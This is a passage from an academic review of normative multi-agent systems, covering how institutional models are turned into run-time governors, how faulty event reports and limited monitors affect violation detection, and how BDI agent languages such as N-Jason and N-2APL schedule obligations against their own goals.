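Because the instances are separate, each contract also gives Bob a new permission to receive, whatever he did under the last one. He could take one chunk from Alice and leave, then do the same to somebody else under another contract, and no instance would record a violation. The designers expect handsets to use information about past behaviour against offenders and to share it through the network, but here there would be no offence to report. An obligation to send would fill this gap, but its deadline would probably have to be an event that closes the contract, and the grid's listing has an event that opens a grid but none that closes one.

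The starting state can also retain some of the excess constraint that the extraction was supposed to remove. Alice has permission to download only her own two chunks from the base station. If Bob disappears, she has to fetch x2 and x4 herself, and the run-time model records two violations against her. The restriction helped to describe a plan for dividing the work in the design-time model, but in a live grid it penalises the victim of a broken agreement. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that either may download any chunk once the other has left, although the governor would then need to detect the departure.

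The scope of an instance affects which violations the institution can detect. One instance per contract works when each norm concerns events within a single contract. Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013), in *I-ABM*, describe a general architecture that creates instances in this way, but their own case study departs from it. Their agents buy and sell goods, and a trader breaks a contract by accepting a better offer from someone else before honouring it. Detecting the breach requires information about both contracts. They therefore put all the contracts into one instance, in which entering a contract as a seller removes permission to enter another as a seller, and likewise for buyers. Separate instances would have had to exchange information, which they say is possible with an extension of the framework.

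### Which guarantees survive

Balke and colleagues say that the design-time traces gave them enough confidence in the norms to move on to the simulation. But they then deleted some of the rules that had produced those traces, and they do not report checking the remaining rules again.

Some properties still hold in the run-time model because they depend only on rules that the designers meant to keep. For example, after receiving a chunk, a handset has no permission to receive another until it sends one. One rule ends this permission and another restores it. Neither rule refers to busy channels or the countdown, so the property holds for any sequence of events.

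Results about what agents *can* do mostly carry over as well. The solver found traces in which Alice and Bob follow every norm and both end up with the whole file. Without the clock events, the run-time model gives the same chunks and permissions for the same sequence of downloads and sends, as long as every chunk arrived in the original trace, so the agents can still satisfy the norms. Results about the number of steps no longer apply, because the time taken now depends on the network.

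Results about what can *never* happen are less secure. A proof that no trace reaches a bad state covers only the traces that the model allows, and deleting constraints allows more of them. For example, the design-time model rules out two handsets downloading on the same channel at once, but the run-time model allows it, and only the base station prevents it. A designer who relied on that property to argue, say, how much energy the handsets save now has to show that the base station enforces the deleted constraints.

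The designer can repeat the checks on the run-time model, since it is still an InstAL specification and the same solver can search it. Some of the bad traces it finds will be physically impossible, such as two simultaneous downloads on one channel, and the designer can dismiss them. If the search finds no bad trace up to a given length, that result does not depend on the physical constraints, which the run-time model omits. The result does still depend on chunks arriving, because the retained rule turns every send into a receipt and the search therefore includes no traces in which a chunk is lost. Making arrival a separate event would let the search cover lost chunks too.

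### How much judgement the extraction takes

Balke and colleagues give a methodology rather than an algorithm. Their criterion is that the two models should have the same normative intentions, and a program cannot check an intention that nobody has written down. Once a designer has marked `transmit` and `creceive` as simulation, for example, a program could delete every rule that starts or ends them and remove them from the conditions of other rules, but the designer still has to decide what to mark. Whether a phone holds a chunk and whether it is busy are both physical facts, but only the first stays in the model, because the sharing norm refers to chunks and not to busy periods.

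Power is harder to classify. The designers removed every rule that ends an agent's power, which suits the grid because power there stands for what a phone can physically do. The same deletion would not work in an auction where the fall of the hammer ends everyone's power to bid, because later bids would still count and the price would keep rising. The auction house can refuse to recognise a late bid, but a chunk is in Bob's memory whether or not anyone recognises it. A rule therefore belongs in the run-time model if its effect exists only because the institution recognises it, which is a better test than whether the rule ends a power.

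The published rules also show how easily a designer can delete too much. The sharing norm depends on a rule that receiving any chunk ends permission to receive every other chunk. This rule is not in bold in the full listing, so a reader who used the bold type to decide which rules to keep would leave it out. A similar rule would remain, but it ends only the permission to receive the same chunk again, and the model never generates a second receipt of a chunk a handset already has. The resulting model would therefore never record a violation of the sharing norm, whatever Bob did. The missing bold is probably a typesetting error, because the chapter's agents check whether a receipt would put their partner in violation. Replaying one trace with a known violation would have exposed the problem, and a designer can run the same test on any extracted model before using it.

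### What the authors demonstrated

Balke and colleagues connected the two sides. Their agents run in Jason, a platform for BDI agents. For every reported action, the governor calls an answer set solver to run the model for one step from the contract's current state and compute the new state. This is the design-time computation without the search, so a governor needs no separate implementation of the rules.

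They call the simulation and its results tangential to their contribution, and they report no measurements of the run-time model. They do not say how long the governor took to respond, how often its record matched what the handsets had done, or whether another designer would have extracted the same model from the same rules. The evidence for the method also comes from a single case. In companion work, Balke, De Vos and Padget combined a normative model with a simulation to quantify the grid's energy use, not to evaluate the extraction.

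Cranefield and colleagues treat the step from a simulation to a live system as small because only the source of the events changes. That is true of the software, but the new source matters a great deal for the accuracy of the record. A simulator can report every event correctly and in order, and the grid's simulated world need never lose a chunk. The false violations described above would appear only once real phones and radios supplied the events.

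The trading study in *I-ABM* used a run-time institution far more heavily. Balke and colleagues ran 2,800 simulations, each with 100 agents and 500 rounds, in which a monitor passed the agents' actions to the institution and stored each new state. The experiment compared levels of fines and numbers of punished violations, so it tested a policy rather than the accuracy of an extracted model. It also assumed that any contract nobody had broken was honoured after five rounds, which is the kind of assumption step 3 should remove. This is harmless in the simulation because agents can default only by taking a second contract. In a real market, the institution would need reports of payments and deliveries, or it would keep recording unpaid contracts as fulfilled.

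The group continued working on running institutions alongside live software. Padget (2019) lists "normative reasoning as a service" and a semantic representation of policy among his current projects.

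## Recording events and detecting violations in a live system

In a live system, the governor has only reports of events, and a wrong report leads to a wrong institutional state even if every rule is right.

### From an act to a stored state

Lee, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms*, connect an InstAL institution to characters in Second Life, an online virtual world. One of their norms covers queues. People wait their turn, but if somebody old or disabled arrives, those already waiting must make space at the front. Such an arrival would reach the institution as follows:

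1. An elderly character walks up to the queue, which changes the virtual environment.
2. Software attached to the characters detects the change and turns it into a symbolic event, such as "elderly person arrives".
3. A message server delivers the event to the institution and to the BDI agents that control the characters.
4. A counts-as rule interprets the event, perhaps as the start of a situation that calls for courtesy. If no rule mentions the event, the institution ignores it.
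5. The governor computes the next state, which now obliges the people in the queue to make space, and stores it.

The agents then receive the new obligation and decide what to do about it.

In this design, the institution gets its evidence from the characters' own sensors. That is harmless if one team wrote all the characters, but in an open system an agent could fail to report that it jumped the queue. It is safer to take reports from a component whose owner has no stake in the outcome, such as the grid's base station. For a language-model agent, the program that carries out tool calls is a natural sensor, because the model cannot act without it. That program can report every call, but not always its effect.

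The governor computes each new state from the last one it stored, so an error can last a long time. If Bob loses his permission to receive because of a false report, he doesn't regain it until the governor next records him sending a chunk.

### How reports go wrong

In the wireless grid, a handset that has received a chunk may not receive another until it has sent one. The table shows how faults along the path would appear in the governor's record.

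| Fault | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor misses an event | Nobody reports that Bob sent x2 | Bob still lacks permission to receive, and Alice appears to lack x2 |
| A report arrives late | Bob's send arrives after Alice's next one | Bob appears to have received twice in a row |
| A report names the wrong agent | The report lists Alice as the sender of x2 | The rules ignore it, because Alice does not have x2, and Bob gets no credit |
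| A report is too coarse | It says that Bob sent something, but not which chunk | The governor cannot tell which chunk Alice now has |
| No counts-as rule matches | Phones report "transmit", but the rules mention only "send" | Nothing changes |

A missed event can make the governor record a false violation or overlook a real one. Suppose Alice sends x1, Bob sends x2, and nobody reports Bob's send. If Alice then sends x3, the governor records a violation by Bob that never happened. If Bob sends x4 instead, Alice has received two chunks in a row, but the governor counts only one and records no violation.

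InstAL makes some of these faults hard to notice. If a report fails a rule's condition, it generates nothing, and the governor continues without an error. Suppose the record wrongly lacks x2 for Alice and she forwards x2 to a third handset. The rules discard the report of this forwarding, although the report is good evidence that an earlier one went missing. An operator should therefore log and investigate every report that had no effect.

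Some violations happen where the institution cannot observe them. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, describe mWater, an electronic market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. A government norm requires the parties to register every transfer within fifteen days, but the local rules leave it to the parties to start the registration. In one example, a user sells a right to another for a fixed period and neither registers the sale. The seller still appears as the owner, and the institution has no mechanism to block further use of the right. It can discover the breach only when a conflict arises, so the designers add a grievance procedure through which other users can report it. The procedure works only if someone notices the breach and cares enough to complain. The complaint may also come weeks later, so the governor needs a way to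 correct an old state.

### Two reports in the wrong order

Suppose Alice and Bob follow the sharing norm by taking turns to send. The network delays Bob's report about x2, so it reaches the governor after Alice's report about x3.

| What happens | True violation | What the governor receives | Recorded violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends x1 | None | Alice sends x1 | None |
| Bob sends x2 | None | Alice sends x3 | Bob receives without permission |
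| Alice sends x3 | None | Bob sends x2 | None |
| Bob sends x4 | None | Bob sends x4 | Alice receives without permission |

When the report about x3 arrives, the record shows that Bob has received x1 and sent nothing since, so the rules treat his receipt of x3 as a violation. When the delayed report arrives, Bob regains his permission and Alice loses hers, because the record now shows that she has received x2. In reality, Alice received x2 first and then regained her permission by sending x3. The record reverses these two events, so Alice also incurs a violation when Bob sends x4, even though the report about x4 arrived on time.

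One delay has produced two false violations. The record is the same as if Alice had sent both of her chunks before Bob sent anything. Unless the reports include the time of each event, nobody can tell the two cases apart afterwards.

If reports carry times, the governor could hold each one for a couple of seconds and sort them before processing. This delays every answer, and a report that arrives after the waiting period still causes an error. Alternatively, the governor could process reports immediately, keep its earlier states, and recompute from the point where a late report belongs. It could then withdraw a mistaken violation, but another handset might already have refused to deal with Bob because of it. A cautious designer would therefore treat new violations as provisional until late reports have had time to arrive.

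Both repairs need synchronized clocks. If Bob's clock is fast by more than the time between two events, sorting by time can put them in the wrong order. Alice's phone could avoid this problem by listing in each report the chunks it has received so far. Her report about x3 would then mention x2, which would signal the governor to wait for the missing report.

### What a monitor can distinguish

The governor went wrong because it treated the order of arrival as the only possible order. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) provides a way to analyse such errors. In its framework, a run is a possible history of the system, and a norm is the set of runs that comply with it. A monitor is a function m that takes the actual run r and returns m(r), the set of runs consistent with the monitor's observations. The monitor reports a violation if every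 run in m(r) breaks the norm, compliance if every run obeys it, and neither if m(r) contains runs of both kinds.

A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it reports is real, and *complete* if it reports every real violation. Any monitor that never rules out the actual run is sound, because if every run in m(r) breaks the norm and r is among them, then r breaks the norm. The governor in the example ruled out the actual run by treating the reported order as the actual order. If it had allowed for both orders, it would have given no verdict on Bob until it had more information.

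Completeness requires the monitor to observe enough detail. In one of their examples, a system repeatedly moves from state q0 to either q1 or q2 and back again. The norm forbids q2, and the monitor observes only the first move. If the system moves to q2 first, the monitor reports a violation. If it moves to q1 first, every continuation eventually breaks the norm except the one that alternates between q0 and q1 forever. Because that continuation is possible, the monitor cannot report a violation, and it misses any that occurs later.

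Combining monitors can help, because the combination rules out every run that any one of them rules out. Suppose exactly one of Alice and Bob should download chunk x5. A monitor that observes only Alice's downloads can never determine whether this norm was violated, and neither can one that observes only Bob's, but the two combined always can. A single monitor that reports only whether *both* handsets downloaded x5 is not enough, because it cannot distinguish one download from none. Monitors in a distributed system should therefore share what they observed, not just their conclusions.

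### Replacing a norm with one the monitor can check

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, ask what to do when better observation is too expensive or impossible. They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can perform on a state. The monitor cannot distinguish two states if every test gives the same result on both, and it cannot distinguish two histories if their states are indistinguishable at every step. A monitor is *perfect* for a norm if it can distinguish every violating history from every compliant one. This is guaranteed if the monitor's tests can express the norm's condition, content and deadline.

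Their example is a road with a limit of 60 mph on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it identifies the cars at 80 as violators but can't distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70. The same camera would catch every violator on a road where nobody drove at 70. Whether a monitor is good enough therefore depends on what the agents can do as well as on the norm.

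The remedy is to replace the norm with a weaker one that the camera can check. Write an obligation as (c, O(φ), d), meaning that once condition c holds, φ must become true before deadline d. Write a prohibition as (c, P(φ), d), meaning that once c holds, φ must not become true before d. For any statement φ, let φ⁻ cover only the observations that guarantee φ, and let φ⁺ cover all the observations compatible with φ. Then:

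- the obligation becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
- the prohibition becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)

Every uncertainty is resolved in the agent's favour. The norm applies only if its condition certainly holds. An obligation counts as met if the agent may have met it, and its deadline counts only once it has certainly passed. A prohibition applies only to what is certainly the forbidden act, and it ends as soon as its deadline may have passed. On the road, "at most 60" becomes "at most 70". (In working out the obligation, the paper prints the observation "over 70" where its own definition gives "60 or 70".)

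Alechina and colleagues prove that every violation of the new norm is also a violation of the original, and that no other norm with this guarantee detects more violations. Finding the new norm can take exponential time, but a designer can do it before the system starts. The time needed to check a norm at run time grows only in proportion to the length of the history, and the monitor has to store only whether the norm is currently active.

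The guarantee can cause the governor to miss violations. In the grid, the governor detects that Alice sent a chunk but not whether Bob received it. Since a send does not prove a receipt, this method would never record a violation of the ban on receiving twice in a row. The grid's run-time model instead counts every send as a receipt, so it can record violations that did not happen.

Another example in the same paper is a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A plausible substitute for a norm, like this check, can easily err in both directions. A lecturer could satisfy it with filler, and it could wrongly flag a lecturer who sent excellent comments without a grade. The check therefore meets the guarantee only if all proper feedback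 has the features the software checks for.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. However, a driver who knows that the camera does not flag a speed of 70 has less reason to drive at 60. The operator could keep 60 as the official limit and use 70 only as the threshold for penalties. The official limit would still guide drivers who care about the rule itself, but it would do little to restrain those who care only about fines.

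### Getting more from limited observation

A monitor can infer actions it did not observe instead of weakening the norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado et al., 2015) proposes two ways of reconstructing unobserved actions and reports that they significantly increase the number of violations detected. For example, if Alice forwards x2 and only Bob had it before, Bob must have sent it to her. Inferences that follow necessarily, like this one, keep the monitor sound as long as their premises are true. If Bob is only the most likely source, assuming he sent it may help the monitor detect more violations but also cause some false alarms.

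Designers can also choose which parts of a system to monitor. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies where to place monitors on a limited budget when each has a cost and covers only part of the system. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* (Criado), the monitor selects which resources to deploy. Agents that discover which parts are unmonitored could commit their violations there, so what is monitored may need to change over time.

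### One governor or several

In the grid simulation, one governor manages all the contracts. Balke and colleagues concede that it could become a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and suggest replicating it. If the governor stops, handsets can either wait, which halts the exchange, or continue without its answers, in which case somebody must report their acts later.

An operator can relieve the bottleneck fairly easily by dividing the contracts among several governors, since each contract has its own instance. The governors need to communicate only about norms that span contracts.

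Dividing the work does not protect a contract if its governor fails. To guard against that failure, the operator needs a second copy of the governor, and both copies must process the reports in the same order. In the example with the delayed report, a copy that received Bob's report on time would show no violations, while a copy that received it late would show two. Replication therefore makes ordering more important, because both copies must use the same order, and that order must be correct.

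Designers can also place a monitor next to each part of the system and have the monitors exchange information. Andreas Bauer and a co-author tested such an algorithm for norms written in temporal logic, which describes how facts may change over time. They found a negligible delay in detecting violations, and the local monitors generally sent fewer messages than a central collector would have needed. Crashes are harder to handle. Bonakdarpour argues that existing logics for run-time checking cannot give consistent verdicts on a distributed system if monitors may crash, and proposes a logic with more possible verdicts.

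### The GOLEM measurements

In *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues built and measured a distributed service of this sort on GOLEM, a platform for running agents. They argue that agents cannot be expected to work out their own permissions, because an agent may lack processing power or battery and may perceive only part of the environment.

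The test world is a grid in which competing agents collect coloured packets and score points by delivering them. An agent can place a flag to tell others that an area has no packets left. The norms forbid placing a flag next to a packet, which would mislead competitors. An agent that breaks this rule loses points.

A program called a container holds the state of the grid and handles every action in it. When an agent attempts an action, the container checks in parallel whether the action is physically possible and whether the norms permit it. Impossible actions fail. If an action is possible but forbidden, it goes ahead and a component called the Social Calculator imposes the sanction. Because agents can act only through the container, the service detects every act. A phone network would not have this advantage.

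The service uses the event calculus and keeps a history of events. To spread the load, the designers split the grid among several containers, each with its own Social Calculator. A container that lacks a fact queries neighbouring containers. One root container synchronises the clocks, so the design still has a central component.

In the first tests, 10, 30 or 50 agents collected 100 packets on a grid of 40 by 40 squares in a single container. The time to answer a query grew linearly with the number of past events:

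T = aE + t₀

E is the number of events and t₀ is the time needed to register everything at the start. The slope a was lower with more agents because the program indexes its history by agent. After 5,000 events, a query about one of ten equally active agents searches up to 500 entries, while a query about one of fifty searches up to 100. But more agents also produce events faster, so a busy system may still slow down.

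The linear growth is a serious drawback for a service that runs for months. The grid's governor avoids it by keeping only the current state of each contract, so the work for each report does not grow with the history. But a governor that has discarded its history cannot correct itself after a late report. A reasonable compromise would be to keep events in full for as long as late reports are likely, then archive them.

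In later tests, the designers compared one, two and four containers. Below about 500 events, a single container was fastest. Between 500 and 3,500 events, two and four containers performed about equally well, and better than one. After 3,500 events, two were better than four. Most of the packets had gone by then, so agents searched more widely and crossed between containers more often. The designers summarise the time with d containers as

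T_d = T/d + ic

where i is the number of interactions between containers and c is the cost of each. Going from two containers to four saves T/4, so it is worthwhile only if the extra interactions cost less than that. An operator should therefore draw the boundaries where agents rarely cross them.

The main machine had a dual-core Intel processor and 4 GB of memory, so the absolute times are a poor guide to performance on current hardware. The four containers also shared only two machines, the second of them slower, and might have performed better with a machine each. The tests covered both permissions and physical possibility, and each recorded time is that of the slower check, so the results do not show how much time the norms alone added. They also leave out the time an outside sensor would need to detect an act and report it, which in a network of phones could easily exceed the time needed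 to evaluate the rules.

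## How agents consult norms while deciding

An accurate institutional state can guide an agent only if the agent learns about it before acting. The agent then has to weigh this information against its goals, deadlines and plans.

### Queries and subscriptions

An agent can query the governor, or it can subscribe and receive norms as percepts, just as it receives information about its surroundings. Lee and colleagues offer both services to their characters in Second Life. Subscribers receive new permissions and obligations after the institution has processed an event, and add them to their beliefs. Other agents can query the governor about their current normative position, and the governor runs the answer set solver for each query.

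When an agent asks "what must I do now?", the governor only needs to read the stored state. When it asks "what follows if I do this?", the governor can copy the state, apply the rules to the proposed event, return the result and discard the copy. For a single act, this takes about as much computation as processing a real event, but questions about several events can take far more. Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) point out in *N-Jason* that an institution can derive the outcome of every order in which a set of events might happen. Five events have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so this is practical only for a few events or when other constraints rule out most of the orders.

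An agent that queries the governor before acting must wait for a network round trip and a run of the solver. An agent that subscribes to norm updates can decide without waiting, but its beliefs may be out of date. Suppose an auction house forbids further bids on a crate because somebody has reported it stolen, and updates take two seconds to arrive. One second after the ban, a subscriber still believes that it may bid, so it bids and violates the ban. A query at that moment would have returned the right answer, but an agent that queries can still violate the ban if it takes effect between the governor's reply and the agent's bid. A lost update is worse than a slow one because the subscriber keeps the wrong belief until another message corrects it.

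The governor could make such cases easier to judge by numbering its states and including the number in every message. If the bidder attaches number 41 to her bid and the ban began in state 42, the governor can treat the violation as excusable. The allowance would need a time limit, or agents could quote old numbers on purpose.

An agent that only queries may also miss a new obligation because it doesn't know to ask. In the Second Life queue, someone who does not see an elderly person arrive has no reason to check. An agent could sensibly subscribe to obligations, since these can begin without it doing anything, and query just before any act with serious consequences. Lee and colleagues report no timings for either service, so it remains unclear when queries become too slow.

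### Plans written for each norm

In conventional BDI programming, the programmer writes a plan for each norm. For example, an obligation to pay triggers a plan that transfers money. Lee and colleagues identify two problems with this approach in their work on N-Jason, a programming language for agents that must deal with norms at run time.

A norm the programmer did not foresee is a problem because it triggers no plan, and such norms are likely in an open system. For example, a robot that can move anywhere in a pub would ignore an obligation to go to the fire exit if none of its plans mentioned that obligation. It could then be sanctioned for a violation it was able to avoid.

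The other problem is that programmers usually rank the plans for norms above all others, so the agent treats norms as hard constraints and never considers whether a violation would be worth its consequences. In their earlier work on Second Life, Lee and colleagues warned that an agent that automatically adopts every obligation as a final goal is in effect regimented. Their own agents carry out an obligation only if it fits the agents' beliefs or serves their main goal, and otherwise ignore it and risk a sanction. But this gives sanctions too little weight, since avoiding a severe one should sometimes be reason enough to comply.

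### From an obligation to a plan

N-Jason extends Jason, the platform behind the wireless grid's BDI agents, so that an agent can use its existing plans to comply with unfamiliar norms. An obligation arrives in InstAL's form

`obl(act, deadline, violation)`

In N-Jason, the obligation `obl(at(0,0), 115, 100)` requires the agent to be at position (0,0) by time 115. The third term is a number indicating how serious a violation is, which becomes the priority of complying. In InstAL, the third term is a violation event. Each plan has an estimated duration, and the agent's own goals can also have deadlines and priorities.

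The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, deals with an obligation as follows:

1. It adds the obligation to the agent's beliefs and looks for a plan that mentions this obligation. If the programmer wrote one, it uses that plan.
2. If there is none, it begins *event reconsideration*. It extracts the act, deadline and priority, and builds an ordinary goal from them: `+!at(0,0)[deadline(115), priority(100)]`. If the agent has any plan for reaching a position, the interpreter adds the obligation to its list of events to handle. If not, the obligation remains a belief and has no further effect.
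3. In *option reconsideration*, it takes the plans for that goal, keeps those whose conditions hold according to the agent's current beliefs, and selects one.
4. In *intention scheduling*, it decides whether the agent has time for the selected plan alongside its other commitments.

The interpreter lists the obligation in step 2, rather than the goal it built, because the agent may already have the same goal independently. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a goal to reach a place by time 1000, with priority 5, and then receives an obligation to be there by time 1030, with priority 10. N-Jason creates two intentions with the same plan so that it can compare the agent's own goal with the institution's obligation. However, the schedule then includes two journeys when one would be enough, which could leave no time for a third task.

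Step 2 works only if the institution and the agent use the same names. If the obligation said `leave(pub)`, the robot would ignore it, even though moving to the exit would achieve the same thing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The deadline also has to be a number, but a deadline in InstAL is an event, such as the closing of an auction, whose timing may be unpredictable, so somebody has to estimate when it will occur.

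A more serious gap is that none of the four steps reacts when a permission ends. N-Jason can handle explicit prohibitions from other kinds of institution, but InstAL has none, so a phone in the wireless grid would need an extra component to turn its missing permission into a prohibition. Without that component, the phone would keep receiving chunks in violation of the sharing norm.

### Which task the agent drops

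N-Jason takes its scheduler from AgentSpeak(RT), a language for agents that work to deadlines (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011, *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines*). The scheduler starts with an empty schedule and considers the agent's intentions from highest priority to lowest. It adds each intention to the schedule if the agent could then meet every scheduled deadline, and drops it otherwise. The agent then carries out the scheduled intentions, earliest deadline first.

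To test a set of intentions, the scheduler arranges them by deadline and checks that, for each intention i,

now + r₁ + r₂ + … + rᵢ ≤ dᵢ

where r is the time an intention still needs and d is its deadline. It does not have to try other orders, because if any order meets every deadline, this one does too.

N-Jason adds a check that keeps a prohibited intention in the schedule only if it has higher priority than every prohibition against it. *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) gives a shorter version in which outranking one matching prohibition seems to be enough. The stricter rule makes more sense, since outranking a weak prohibition should not let an intention override a strong one.

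Suppose that at time 0 an agent has a goal that takes 50 units of time and is due by time 60, and an obligation that takes 30 units and is due by time 70. If the agent worked in deadline order, it would achieve the goal at time 50 but meet the obligation at time 80, after its deadline. The table shows what the scheduler does, and what happens if the obligation is due by time 90 instead.

| Obligation's deadline | Higher priority | Deadline test | Result |
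|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Goal | 50 ≤ 60, but 80 > 70 | Drops the obligation |
| 70 | Obligation | 50 ≤ 60, but 80 > 70 | Drops the goal |
| 90 | Goal | 50 ≤ 60 and 80 ≤ 90 | Keeps both |
| 90 | Obligation | 50 ≤ 60 and 80 ≤ 90 | Keeps both |

If an obligation's deadline is later than a goal's, the agent works on the goal first, even if the obligation has higher priority. Priority determines only what the agent drops when it cannot do everything.

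The N-Jason paper's example does not follow this test. A robot in a pub receives three orders at time 100, and each takes 10 units to serve. Two customers want their beer by 130, one with priority 20 and the other with priority 10. A third customer, with priority 10, wants his by 115. The paper drops the third customer's order as infeasible, but if the robot served him first, it would finish the three orders at 110, 120 and 130 and meet every deadline. The example seems to schedule orders by priority and never rearrange them. In the table's last row, that method would have the agent meet the obligation at 30 and drop a goal it had time for.

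In the example, a fire alarm then obliges the robot to be at the exit, (0,0), by time 115, with priority 100. The robot has no plan for fire alarms, but it can move, so it goes to the exit before serving the next customer. Under the published rules, it would then go back inside. If the alarm sounds at time 102, while the robot is serving the first customer, it can reach the exit at 107, finish that order at 115 and deliver the next by 125, all within its deadlines. The obligation only required it to reach the exit, so the institution should also have prohibited it from serving beer during the alarm.

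An agent cannot comply with an obligation if the message about it arrives too late. In the worked example with the deadline of 70, the agent must start on the obligation by time 40. If the message arrives at 45, the scheduler drops the obligation regardless of its priority. If the message arrives at 30 and the obligation has the higher priority, the agent abandons its current goal after spending 30 of the required 50 time units on it.

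The agent may also drop an obligation too early. If the goal has the higher priority and turns out to need only 35 units, the agent could meet the obligation at 65, but the scheduler will already have discarded it. Receiving the same obligation again would not help, because N-Jason ignores any percept that the agent already believes. A simple improvement would be to keep dropped obligations on a list until their deadlines pass and test them again whenever the agent finishes something early.

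These results depend on accurate durations. N-Jason assumes they are fixed and known. AgentSpeak(RT) instead lets the programmer choose how confident the agent must be of finishing in time, and uses longer estimates when the required confidence is higher. Requiring more confidence makes the agent more likely to finish what it takes on in time, but it also makes the agent drop some obligations it would probably have met.

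Vikhorev and colleagues prove that, in an unchanging environment, the agent completes its scheduled intentions on time with the chosen confidence. Lee and colleagues built a prototype of N-Jason but did not measure its performance, which they leave to future work. The pub example shows how the mechanism is meant to work, but the paper does not show how often an N-Jason agent would comply with real norms or how much the extra reasoning would slow it down.

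### Whose priorities count

In N-Jason, the message that announces an obligation sets its priority. If an institution sent every obligation with priority 1000, its norms would override the agent's goals in every conflict and would again be hard constraints. The agent must also check who sent the message, because anyone who can forge an obligation can make the agent carry out any of its plans.

N-2APL, an earlier language described in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012), avoids the problem of inflated priorities. In N-2APL, the message names the sanction, and the agent's own ranking determines how much the sanction matters. In the paper's example, a researcher has agreed to review papers for a conference that blacklists late reviewers. She worries more about being blacklisted by a major conference than by a small workshop, but she may still miss the deadline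 if she has to deal with a family emergency. Alechina and colleagues call an agent *social* if it ranks every obligation above its own goals, and *selfish* if it does the reverse. A selfish agent still meets its obligations when it has time, and a social agent violates an obligation if it has no feasible plan to meet it.

An N-Jason programmer could get a similar effect by translating the institution's numbers into the agent's own ranking when the interpreter extracts them. The rest of the strategy is built into the language, and Lee and colleagues concede that this prevents programmers from writing rules for deliberate violations. It also lets existing Jason agents respond to norms without new plans, although their behaviour may surprise their programmers.

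N-2APL can also run several plans at once, unless they need the agent's undivided attention. A researcher can eat a sandwich on the train while reviewing a paper, but she cannot review two papers at the same time. If the goal and the obligation in the worked example could run in parallel, the agent would finish them at times 50 and 30, without conflict. N-Jason runs one plan at a time, so it would drop one of them unnecessarily.

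Both languages rank priorities but never add them up, so an agent can pay more in fines than it needs to. Suppose an agent has seven obligations due in 60 units of time. One takes all 60 units and carries a fine of 10 if missed, while the other six take 10 units each and carry fines of 9 each. The scheduler keeps the obligation with the largest fine and drops the other six, so the agent pays 54 when it could have met those six and paid 10.

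Alechina and colleagues accept that their scheduler may miss the best set of plans, because finding that set is NP-complete, whereas their scheduler's running time grows only with the square of the number of plans. They also show that prohibitions with deadlines would make scheduling intractable, so prohibitions in N-2APL have no end date. An agent that has to decide within seconds may well be better off with a quick decision that is sometimes poor than with a perfect one that arrives too late.

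### Adding up goals and penalties

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, take the opposite approach. Their agent has no ready-made plans. It generates every sequence of actions that achieves at least one of its goals, up to a fixed length, and gives each plan π a utility:

Utility(π) = total value of the goals achieved − total penalty for the norms violated

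An answer set solver finds the plans and selects one with the highest utility. With the seven fines above, such an agent would pay 10.

Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the agent to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10. The paper compares three plans:

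- The agent runs only the hospital, which gives 25.
- It achieves both goals but violates the ban on building twice, which gives 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- It achieves both goals without a violation, which gives 43.

The agent chooses the last plan. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the one with two violations, because the camp is worth more than the penalties. It would accept at most three violations for the sake of the camp.

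The example also shows how a norm can create a bad incentive. The agent chooses whether to perform the actions that detect shocks and poison, and each norm takes effect only after one of those actions. An agent that never tests the water never has to stop the supply, so the highest-scoring plan may be to skip the test. The designer can prevent this by having someone else's report activate the norm, or by making the test an obligation.

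The published code also omits the formal scenario's condition that building is allowed only while no shock has been detected. Building requires an evacuated area, evacuation requires a detected shock, and no action clears the detection, so restoring the condition would make the shelter impossible to build and leave only the plan worth 25.

Planning by utility requires somebody to express every goal and sanction in the same unit, which is easy for fines but much harder for a damaged reputation or a delayed rescue. An agent that plans this way also adapts more slowly, because it has to generate a new plan when new obligations arrive, while N-Jason revises its schedule. Shams and colleagues describe how such an agent could replan, but their proof-of-concept implementation does not include replanning.

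Shams and colleagues list N-2APL among the approaches that select plans to ensure compliance. That seems unfair, since a selfish N-2APL agent may violate any norm that conflicts with its goals. The description better fits NoA, an older design whose agents always comply because they have no goals of their own that could conflict with norms. N-2APL actually differs from the work of Shams and colleagues in whether the agent ranks its reasons or adds them up.

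### Reasoning about what an act counts as

All these agents wait for the institution to announce a norm. An agent that knows the counts-as rules can also predict the institutional effects of its actions for itself. *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents* (Criado, Argente and colleagues) gives a BDI agent such rules in the form ⟨BF, IF, C⟩, meaning that a physical fact BF (a raised hand) counts as an institutional fact IF (a bid) in a context C (an open lot).

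The agent may be unsure of what it perceives, so each belief has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. The certainty of the institutional fact is the product of the other two:

certainty(IF) = certainty(BF) × certainty(C)

If the agent is 0.9 certain that a rival raised his hand and 0.8 certain that the lot was open, it can multiply the two to get 0.72 certainty that he bid. This is valid only if the two beliefs are independent, and they may not be if both are based on the same blurred camera image.

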